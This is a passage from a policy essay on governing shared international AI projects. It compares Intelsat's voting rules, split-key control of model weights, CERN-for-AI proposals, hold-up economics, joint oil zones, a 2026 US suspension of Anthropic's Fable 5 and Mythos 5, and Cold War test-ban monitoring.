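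Comsat, the largest owner, also managed Intelsat. It designed the system, chose most contractors and signed the contracts, under the general direction of the members' committee. Intelsat had no legal existence apart from its members. The *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) describes Comsat as the manager of a joint venture, with power to act for the consortium. As manager, Comsat also prepared the information that the other owners used when they voted.

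The voting rules determined how much the other members could do about it. The committee tried to act unanimously. When it couldn't, ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, which the United States held by itself. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the winning side needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held.

| Decision | Votes needed | What the United States needed besides its own 61 |
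|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority | Nothing |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5 | 12.5 votes |
| Key choices for the first global system, after 60 days without a decision | 69.5 | 8.5 votes |

Nothing could pass without the United States. The other members held 39 votes in total and could block an important decision only by withholding more than 26.5 of them. Britain, France and West Germany had too few, with 20.6 between them. All the West European members together had 30.5, which was enough to block, but on the choices that mattered most at the start they could do so for only 60 days. After that the Americans needed 8.5 votes from other members and could get them without Europe. The original quotas of Canada, Australia and Japan add up to exactly 8.5, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

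Another clause preserved the American majority as membership grew. New members reduced every existing quota proportionally, but states outside the original list could hold no more than 17% in total, so the American quota could not fall below 61% × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

Intelsat worked under these rules. Its first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel across the Atlantic. The next series reached the Pacific, and a third completed global coverage in July 1969, in time for the Moon landing. That was later than the agreement's target of late 1967, but still quick for a consortium that grew from eleven countries to about eighty by 1971. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system, so Intelsat, like NAAIMES, is an example of cooperation among friends.

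The interim agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the parties aimed to have them in force a year later. They promised that any new system would protect existing investments and give every party a chance to influence general policy. However, the interim rules stayed in force until they were replaced, so delay favoured the United States. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

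The weaker members got much of what they had waited for. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) made Intelsat a legal entity that owned its satellites, and tied each member's investment to its use of the system. Every state had one vote in a new assembly, but a board with weighted votes still made the main business decisions. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and Comsat's management contract would end after six years.

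A 40% holder could still block most decisions, because the board usually needed a two-thirds majority. But the board could also act if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their shares. The United States therefore needed three allies to be certain of blocking a decision, and at least three to pass one. By the early 1980s its share of the investment had fallen to about a quarter.

Of the three cases, Intelsat best supports starting work before settling authority, because its final terms were fairer than its first. But the United States controlled it for nearly nine years, while companies were learning to build satellites. Comsat had to spread contracts among members in rough proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, and American bids were usually better. When France and West Germany built their own satellite, Symphonie, they needed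 an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed only if they did not use the satellite commercially, and Europe then developed its own rocket.

### What the partners never left open

All three arrangements support a narrower version of premise 3. The parties postponed questions such as who owns Antarctica or who should ultimately run the satellite system, but they settled who would make daily decisions. Each Antarctic station has a national government in charge of it, NASA's chair can break most deadlocks on the space station, and Comsat's votes carried ordinary business in Intelsat. An AI facility could likewise start without an agreed international authority, but somebody would have to be able to make daily decisions from the first day.

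#### A joint test facility

Authority is easiest to divide in a laboratory for testing models. The developer can keep authority over its weights and the tester over its questions, much as partners in a space station keep authority over their own modules. The secure enclave that Trask and colleagues tried with Google's model already works this way, and it also determines in advance who sees the results.

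The decisions left to the members are mostly about access to the laboratory, such as whose model is tested first and whether an institute from a non-member state may use it. The space station's rules are a reasonable starting point. Each partner could have a fixed number of testing hours and choose who uses them, while outsiders would need every partner's consent. If the host closed the laboratory, the others would lose some time and money, but they could open another one elsewhere with the same software.

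#### Shared computing

Partners can also divide computing time, as they do on LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. Half of its capacity goes to a joint European body, and the countries that helped pay for the supercomputer divide the other half according to their contributions. Each country can choose which researchers use its share, and the results belong to the users unless they have agreed otherwise.

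Responsibility for safety is harder to divide. On the space station, the owner of a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. If ten states share one cluster of chips, no single state owns the part running a suspicious job. A state with 5% of the time might use it to make a published model more dangerous. The partners would need a common rule about which jobs to refuse, and someone with enough access to enforce it. They should not set that rule by votes weighted by contribution, because the state that pays most may also gain most from a risky experiment, while the harm could fall on all ten.

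Control also stays with any state that can disable the facility. The host state can cut off the electricity or seize the building, and the state that licenses exports of the chips can block replacements. A treaty can make such actions unlawful, but if a state took them anyway, the other members would still lose the computer. They could reduce this risk by putting clusters in several countries, at a higher cost.

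#### A jointly built model

Once several states have trained a model together, it is much harder to divide. Training a model with a trillion weights may take tens of thousands of chips, but the weights can fit on a portable drive and a few servers can run a copy. A partner that left the space station with its own module wouldn't have a working station, whereas a partner that left an AI project with the weights would have the whole model. The other partners couldn't prove that it had deleted its copy.

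A state that holds the model's weights can make all three decisions alone. It can admit any user it likes, see whatever the model produces on its machines, and keep running the model after everyone else has voted to stop. If only one state holds the weights, the others depend on its goodwill. If every state holds them, that dependence ends, but the partners can no longer enforce a joint decision to shut the model down.

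Cryptography offers a partial solution. The partners can encrypt the weights and split the key so that several of them must combine their shares to use it. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line whose value at zero is 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x, and gives each state one point on it, giving f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Two points determine a line, so any two states can work back to 7. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one state can't recover the key alone. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. If three states must agree, the computer uses a parabola instead of a line, and for larger numbers it uses polynomials of higher degree.

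Splitting access to a model into shares turns a question about control into one about authority, because the partners must choose how many shares are enough to unlock it. If there are n shares and k of them unlock the model, any n − k + 1 holders can keep it locked. With five states holding one share each and k = 3, any three can unlock the model and any three can keep it locked. With k = 5, each state has a veto. A high k protects against a reckless majority, but it also lets one government hold up the rest, perhaps over a matter unrelated to AI.

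The split key has a serious weakness. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. The partners would have to run the model only inside secure hardware, which today suits small models better than the largest ones. The hardware would also have to require fresh permission at short intervals, such as daily, because a key used only once would not let the partners stop the model later. Even then, staff would leave knowing how they had trained the model, and a partner with enough access could train an imitation on its answers.

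### The proposals

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" refer to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. CERN's founders settled authority over the laboratory before they built it, though the comparison is often used to argue for starting quickly. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Open publication removes most disputes over access to results, but this rule would be the hardest for an AI laboratory to copy, because nobody can take back model weights that people have downloaded.

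Proposals with this label differ greatly. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues consider a joint project that would do only safety research, with large computing resources and access to companies' models. Companies would keep control of those models, so the project would need to make few decisions about shutting anything down. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may refuse access for security reasons, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from companies that need them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a far larger, European-led laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). It would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years and have tiers of membership for states outside the core. Tiers are a sensible way to admit users without trusting them all equally, but they reproduce the Antarctic problem,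 because those who can contribute least have the least say.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. It would then be clear who can shut a model down. But the ban requires the global authority that states have so far refused to create, so the plan can't serve as a first step for governments that want to postpone the question of authority. It would also put enormous power in one place.

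Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, prefer the satellite consortium Intelsat as a model. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that AGI will be used mainly for commercial purposes, so a business that states own together is a closer comparison than a physics laboratory or the Manhattan Project. They see Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build a strategically important technology and leave both the United States and its allies better off than if the Americans had acted alone. MacAskill has since outlined a project in which the United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, the model's weights would be encrypted, and the key would be divided among the founding members. The United States could then decide most matters but could not take the model on its own.

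This is the most realistic of the proposals about power, since the leader might accept its terms. The history of Intelsat also suggests three objections.

- The allies put up with American control because they expected a renegotiation, and they got one. An interim majority would be worth much more in a project to build AGI. If the model became as capable as its builders hope, whoever controlled it in the first few years might never need to renegotiate.
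- A bad decision in Intelsat wasted money, and the members shared the loss in proportion to their quotas. A bad decision about a dangerous model could harm people in countries with no quota at all.
- The United States needed foreign partners to complete a telephone call. It does not need them to run a model, although it does depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for the chips. Its allies' bargaining power comes from that supply chain and from their money, and Trump's remark about not wanting to integrate was made about China, so it does not settle what he would accept from allies.

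To address the danger of a single controller, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories in different countries in a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. If one laboratory misused its AI or lost control of it, the others could help defend against it. This protects the members from one another better than a single laboratory would, but it also gives thieves more places to steal from, and a vote to shut everything down would have to succeed in every laboratory at once.

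The Paris Peace Forum presented Bengio's newer plan for states to pool their resources. Under this plan, a group without the United States or China could give its members more equal votes than Intelsat did, because no single state would contribute most of the money and technology. But the group would probably still buy American chips, and its members would have no vote on whether the supply continued. Foreign users of American models similarly had no say in the decision that ended their access in 2026.

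## How unresolved control affects investment

Premise 4 is that governments and companies will pay for joint work without knowing who will end up in charge. Businesses faced this problem long before AI. A company that builds a parts factory next to its only customer can't move it afterwards, so the customer can wait until the factory is finished and then demand a lower price. This is a simple case of hold-up. A company that expects it may decide not to build, which leaves both sides worse off.

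Contracts do not fully solve the problem, because none covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that the owner of an asset decides the matters a contract leaves out. Ownership therefore affects investment, because each side knows in advance who will have the stronger position when they bargain again. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extended the theory to groups of people who share several assets. Broadly, they concluded that whoever makes the most important investment should own the asset it depends on. They also argued against giving two people a veto over the same asset, because each could then hold up the other.

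Agreements about AI are bound to leave out a great deal. Negotiators who set up a joint test facility in 2026 can't foresee what the models of 2030 will do or which results governments will want to keep secret. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a state often has no court that could make another state pay.

### When it pays to join

Suppose state A hosts a test facility, and state B can spend 40 to adapt to it by training staff and rewriting its own tests. B receives 50 if it keeps its access. If A shuts it out, B receives only 10, because some of the new skills are useful elsewhere. The numbers are invented, and B can't recover the 40. If p is the chance that A shuts B out, B invests only if

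50(1 − p) + 10p ≥ 40

The left side simplifies to 50 − 40p, so B invests only if p is at most 25%.

Hold-up can prevent the investment even if A never shuts anyone out. Once B has spent its 40, keeping access is worth 40 to it (50 instead of 10), so it would pay A up to that amount. If they split that 40 evenly, B pays 20 and is left with 30, which is less than the 40 it spent. B expects this and doesn't invest, so the two states lose a project that would have produced a net gain of 10.

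Now suppose there is no fee but B thinks p is 40%. B's expected return is 34, so it won't invest without some protection. The table compares three kinds of protection.

| Arrangement | Chance that B loses access | Expected return | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | 34 | 40 | −6 |
| A pays B 20 if it shuts B out | 40% | 42 | 40 | +2 |
| A also needs the vote of state C, which agrees half the time | 20% | 42 | 40 | +2 |
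| B pays 2 more to use a second site, with its own 40% risk | 16% | 43.6 | 42 | +1.6 |

A *guarantee* of g raises the highest risk B will accept from 25% to 10/(40 − g), which is 50% when g is 20. But B has to believe that A will pay. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, a guarantee of 20 is worth 10, the limit falls to 33%, and B stays out.

A vote helps only if it can change the outcome. If C always sides with A, the risk remains 40%. Intelsat's smaller members could vote on ordinary matters, but the American share alone was a majority. A full veto would protect B better but create the problem that Hart and Moore identified. After a security leak, B could refuse to let A close the facility until A made an unrelated concession. Anticipating this, A might prefer not to build the facility.

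A *second site* helps only if its risk is independent of the first site's. The table assumes this, so B loses access to both sites 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if both sites depend on chips that the same government licenses, one decision could close both. The risk of losing both would then be 40%, and B would lose 8 instead of 6.

### The value of waiting

Even a risk below the 25% limit can delay an investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that investors who can't get their money back but can postpone the decision should often wait for more information.

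Suppose p is 20%, and B will find out in a year whether A intends to shut it out. If B invests now, its expected net gain is 42 − 40 = 2. If it waits, it invests only if access turns out to be safe, which has an 80% chance and yields a net gain of 10. Waiting therefore has an expected net gain of 8, minus any expected loss from the delay. B should wait unless a year's delay would reduce the gain of 10 by more than 7.5.

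The calculation assumes that B learns something by waiting. If everyone expects the question of control to stay open for decades, B gains nothing by postponing its decision. But an interim rule with a renegotiation date gives cautious investors a reason to hold back until that date has passed. Intelsat avoided this problem, probably because its members wanted telephone service immediately.

### Drilling in disputed waters

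Oil and gas companies are a good test of premise 4 because they spend large sums on equipment they can't move, sometimes in waters that two states claim.

Australia and Indonesia signed the Timor Gap Treaty in 1989. They had not agreed on a seabed boundary, so the treaty set up a joint zone and split the revenue from its central part equally. The legal position was worse than in an ordinary border dispute because Indonesia had invaded East Timor in 1975 and most countries didn't recognise its rule. Portugal, the former colonial power, challenged the treaty at the International Court of Justice. Companies nevertheless signed eleven contracts with the zone's joint authority and in 1995 found a large gas field, Bayu-Undan.

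East Timor voted for independence in 1999, so one of the two states that had granted the licences lost its claim. The United Nations administration and Australia kept the existing terms in force, and Phillips Petroleum and its partners went ahead with a first phase that cost about $1.8 billion. But in 2001 Phillips postponed the gas pipeline to Darwin because it didn't know how the new state would tax the project. The company reached an understanding with East Timor's leaders that December. A new treaty, which gave East Timor 90% of the revenue, took effect in 2003, and the companies then committed about $1.5 billion more to the pipeline and a gas plant. They made both investments before Australia and East Timor agreed on a permanent boundary in 2018, although they wouldn't build the pipeline until they knew the tax terms.

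Malaysia and Thailand agreed in 1979 to develop 7,250 square kilometres of the Gulf of Thailand together and leave the boundary open for fifty years. They then spent eleven years negotiating the powers of the joint authority and reconciling their different systems for licensing oil companies. Companies signed the first contracts in 1994 and began producing gas in 2005. Output later reached roughly a billion cubic feet a day. The boundary was still unsettled after 1990, but companies now had an authority that could sign contracts with them.

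The zone that Japan and South Korea agreed on in 1974 has been the least successful. It covers about 82,000 square kilometres, more than ten times the Malaysian-Thai area. Companies drilled seven wells there in the 1980s and found nothing worth producing. Both governments have to appoint companies before exploration can start, so either can stop it by doing nothing. Japan also has a reason to wait, because either state can end the agreement from June 2028 and a new boundary would probably put most of the zone on Japan's side. In the 1980s, international courts began to give more weight to distance from the coast than to the shape of the seabed. The dry wells are a simpler explanation for the lack of investment, though, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the unresolved boundary.

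Settling the boundary doesn't guarantee investment either. Greater Sunrise, a gas field near Bayu-Undan discovered in 1974, had produced nothing by the end of 2025, seven years after the boundary treaty. Its owners and the Timorese government disagreed about which country the gas should be piped to.

The three zones support a narrow form of premise 4. Investors will tolerate unresolved sovereignty if somebody can grant a licence and keep to its terms. The states could also postpone settling the boundary because oil has a market price and they could divide the revenue, which is easier than dividing access to a dangerous AI model.

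### A fighter with disputed leadership

France and Germany announced a joint fighter aircraft in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The fighter is the centre of the Future Combat Air System, which also includes drones and a data network. The whole system could cost about €100 billion. The French company Dassault leads work on the fighter, and Airbus represents Germany and Spain.

Dassault and Airbus disagree about what leading means. Dassault wants the power to choose subcontractors and make design decisions, while Airbus wants to keep the agreed division of work. The dispute delayed a €3.2 billion contract for preparatory work until December 2022. The governments then planned to decide by the end of 2025 whether to build a demonstrator aircraft to test the design, but missed that deadline. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether the two countries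 needed the same aircraft, since France wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

The partners paid about 3% of the estimated total while leadership was in dispute, then did not make the next, larger commitment. Different military needs probably contributed to that as much as uncertainty about who was in charge. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a single design has to compromise between those needs, and the country that leads the design gets the aircraft it prefers.

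Disputes over control can divert money into separate projects. In 1985 France left a European fighter project, partly over design leadership, and built the Rafale by itself, while Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter. Europe paid to develop two aircraft, so the leadership dispute probably increased its total spending.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that would use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did.

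Three days later, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes it as a private letter that required American permission before any foreigner could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

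The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and objected that the order had not followed a transparent legal process. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

Access returned in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and later news reports show.

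| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Some American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Some American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |
| 10 September | The public | Also the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The order was aimed only at foreigners, but as a result the whole public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. American organisations also lost access to Mythos 5, though they were the first to regain it. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, had used Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses, according to NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7*.

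The settlement looks a little like hold-up because Anthropic, an American company, had already invested in building and releasing the model when the government made access conditional on government approval. In his letter lifting the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned the company's promises to deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised government testers wider access before release and computing power for their research. But the government gave security as its reason for the order, and some of these commitments continued earlier work.

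OpenAI was also affected, and limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules for companies as "ad hoc", because Washington had not decided what role it wanted in checking models before release. B knows p in the worked example, but a foreign buyer in July 2026 had no published rule and only one short interruption from which to estimate it.

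### The "trusted partners" idea

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. The partners could have been countries or companies. Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he argued access was also in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. This is the worked example's argument from B's side, since A loses customers if p is too high.

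Other allies were less blunt. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said both sides would benefit if Europeans used the best models. The Indian Express reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. In Europe and Britain, many officials saw the suspension as a reminder of their dependence. In India, founders and investors debated whether to build more at home, put more money into open models or keep using foreign ones.

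There is no public sign that the G7 adopted the scheme, but Washington kept using the phrase "trusted partner". Fortune (2026) reported that the letter restoring Mythos 5 on 26 June allowed its release to "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic's account shows that these were American organisations. By September the Trump administration was running a "trusted partner" programme that gave selected companies early access to advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion about its membership. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

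Foreign institutions had to negotiate individually. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but the two sides argued for months about what type of access it would get and how much, and the American order complicated the talks. ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) also reports that ENISA did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

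Britain's experience is closest to that of state B. It had put £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute, and it had some of the best access of any foreign government. The institute was among the first testers of the original Mythos outside the United States and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1. A British government source told the Financial Times that officials worried this might be "a sign of what is to come". ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reports the remark in Portuguese. Britain has not lost its whole investment, because the institute's staff and tools are still useful for testing other models. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the American government made the decision, and the remedy depends on which did. Britain could sign a contract with a company,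 but only the American government can promise not to issue another order.

### Effects on spending

If Macron was right, foreign buyers should have started to leave American models after June. No published figures isolate such an effect. Total sales wouldn't reveal it, because demand for AI was growing quickly for other reasons. A better test would compare spending by foreign customers and similar American customers before and after 12 June. Both groups lost Fable 5, but only the foreign customers learned that an order could single them out. If their spending then grew more slowly than the American customers' spending, fear of another shut-off would be a likely cause.

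National AI budgets are no easier to interpret, since many large programmes began before the suspension.

- India approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for its national AI programme in March 2024.
- Canada announced C$2 billion for computing and related support in April 2024.
- The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025.

Governments were therefore already paying to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The suspension may have strengthened the case for such spending, but it can't have caused budgets that were set before it. Programmes started after June 2026 would be better evidence of its effect, especially if ministers funded them with money taken from shared projects.

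### Pax Silica and the chip rule

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners in the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026) reports that the declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and calls for protecting private investment and acting against economic coercion. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, which Anews reports will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. A Chinese spokesperson repeated Beijing's objection to exclusive groupings.

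The declaration could encourage investment by making supplies of chips and minerals more reliable, but reports of its text don't mention any guarantee that the United States will keep its technology available to its partners. A working group could still help, for example by agreeing on how much notice Washington will give before it restricts a model, or on compensation for partners that lose access. Such terms would correspond to the guarantee in the worked example.

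The same day, BIS (2026), the American bureau that administers export controls, announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The rule now covers data centres anywhere in the world that give companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

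The rule matters most for investment because it can apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. If the owner starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit, it needs American authorisation, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to check whether their existing operations need authorisation within 90 days. The owner's position is similar to hold-up, since it has paid for the chips and another party decides which customers it may serve. It isn't hold-up in the strict sense because Washington isn't asking the owner for money.

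The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore. Singapore signed a declaration about secure supply chains on the same day that its largest partner announced these new limits on supplying it. The limits have a reasonable security justification, because smugglers can move chips through a trading centre. But they also show that membership of an American-led group doesn't protect a country from American controls.

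### Less investment, or investment elsewhere

Total spending is the strongest evidence that open questions of control don't discourage investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Much of this is for AI data centres, and the companies planned it while no international authority over AI existed.

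These companies know who controls what they are building, though. They own the data centres, and the main authority over them is a government they can lobby and take to court. The spending therefore shows that investors don't need a settled international authority when they control the systems themselves. It gives little indication of whether they would fund a facility that a foreign state could close to them. The companies are also racing each other, so a year's delay would be expensive, and by Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning they have little to gain by waiting.

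The Centre for Future Generations proposes a shared, European-led laboratory that would cost about €11 billion a year. That is less than 2% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, but no group of governments has agreed to pay for it. Unresolved control may be one reason, but so may tight budgets and doubts about whether governments could run a competitive laboratory.

Unresolved control can also redirect investment without reducing it, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose B could build its own test facility for 45 and get the same 50 from it, a net gain of 5 with no risk that A shuts it out. Joining A's facility has an expected net gain of 10 − 40p, which is below 5 whenever p is above 12.5%. At a risk of 20%, B would still join A if that were its only choice, but now it builds at home. Without the risk, B would have spent 40 to join A and gained 10. Instead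 it spends 45 and gains 5, so looking only at spending would wrongly suggest that the dispute over control had helped.

The evidence fits a shift of investment into separate projects better than a general fall in investment. France and its former partners built two fighters, and governments were paying for their own AI computing before any of them had agreed to build a large shared laboratory. The joint sea zones are a partial exception, because the gas lay in disputed waters and neither state could lawfully develop it alone. Partners have more reason to agree on who may sign a contract when they have no national alternative.

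Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for cheap work that keeps its value if a partner leaves. For example, a safety institute that helps write a common test can still use it at home. The premise is weakest for large shared computers and jointly trained models, which require a large initial investment and which the richest members could build alone. Poorer members can't, so they lose the most when richer members do.

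Building at home also gives a state less independence than the example assumes. A Singaporean data centre that uses American chips needs American permission to buy more of them, and to serve some customers with the chips it already has. A state can further reduce its exposure to foreign control by running models with published weights, which no government can switch off from abroad, but it gives up whatever advantage the best closed models have.

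## Monitoring nuclear tests while inspection was disputed

Premise 5 is that joint technical work makes a later settlement easier and does not replace it. AI diplomacy is too young to show whether that is true, but nuclear testing has a much longer record. Scientists from rival states began planning how to monitor a test ban in 1958, and governments adopted a complete ban in 1996. For most of that time, the two sides disagreed about whether foreigners could inspect the site of a suspicious event.

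### The Geneva experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had made a test ban popular. The Soviet Union at first wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, because it feared that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted the controls first. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that ending tests was a political matter, but agreed to the meeting a month later.

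According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments understood the meeting differently. The Soviet government thought a treaty was coming and the experts were a formality, while the US government thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, but the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

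Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva that July and August. They quickly agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water, which spread debris and sound waves over long distances. Underground tests were harder because, if the debris stays buried, the only signals are seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should record the ground moving up first, whereas an earthquake should move it down first at some stations.

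The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations, or "control posts". Two American physicists calculated that a network able to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton would need about 650. The British delegation suggested a compromise, and the experts recommended a version with 170 to 180 posts, the figure in the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Ten of the posts would be on ships, and each post on land would have about ten seismographs.

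The experts expected this network to identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their recommendation that inspection teams visit the sites of such events. All these figures were based on a single fully contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957.

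### What the next tests seemed to show

The United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada in October 1958, and two of them produced useful seismic data. In January 1959, US negotiators told the Soviet side that the Geneva network would identify most explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might resemble a five-kiloton test.

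Another American, Albert Latter, then worked out how a state could cheat by "decoupling", which means exploding a bomb in an underground cavity large enough that the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently. The seismic signal might then be up to 300 times weaker, though a White House panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Soviet delegates were outraged that a country negotiating a ban would pay people to invent ways around it.

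The Soviets also refused for months to discuss the new data, saying that the American seismographs weren't the type the experts had specified. Time reported that the Soviets had embraced the 180-station plan "as if they had thought of it themselves". Some of their later criticisms had more merit. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two tests were calibrated well enough to measure their size, and the Americans had included in their averages readings from distances where seismic waves are naturally weak. A joint working group failed to agree on a statement in late 1959, so each delegation attached its own.

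The American revision was much too pessimistic. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year resembled five-kiloton tests. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was roughly zero. They now compared surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior, instead of relying on the direction of the first movement, which background noise often hides. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Several researchers noticed this in the early 1960s, too late to help the negotiators.

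The dispute greatly increased US funding for seismology. Before 1960 the government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic research in the field. The White House panel recommended about $18 million, and Congress provided it. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States.

### Staff, vetoes and quotas

Technical and political questions merged almost at once. Western experts pointed out that someone at a station could make a seismograph record an upward movement as a downward one by switching a few wires, so they rejected any system that relied on many stations staffed by the country under suspicion. The Soviet government, however, saw foreign staff as potential spies.

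The two sides also disagreed about who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unidentified suspicious event to trigger one automatically. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member, which would have let Moscow block any inspection of its own territory.

Later they argued over a fixed number of inspections a year on Soviet soil.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
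|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No quota |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

Better data helped narrow the gap. In 1960 American officials thought that inspecting about 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating, which they expected to mean 20 inspections. By 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union of magnitude 4.75 or more, the limit in their earlier proposal. Under the 30% rule, that justified three to five inspections, close to Khrushchev's offer. Washington still asked for at least eight, partly because it now wanted to ban smaller underground tests too, and smaller earthquakes are more common. President John Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any quota that Moscow would accept.

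Suppose that one of 12 unidentified events is a secret test and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 25% chance of finding it, and nine have a 75% chance. If two of the events are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to about 45% and 95%. A seismologist can estimate how many unidentified events there will be, but can't determine from seismology whether a 25% risk of being caught is enough to deter a government, or how many foreign inspections that government should tolerate.

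Even the magnitude limit had political consequences that nobody understood at the time. In early 1960 the two sides came close to agreeing on a treaty that would ban underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more. American experts converted magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, with the formula

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

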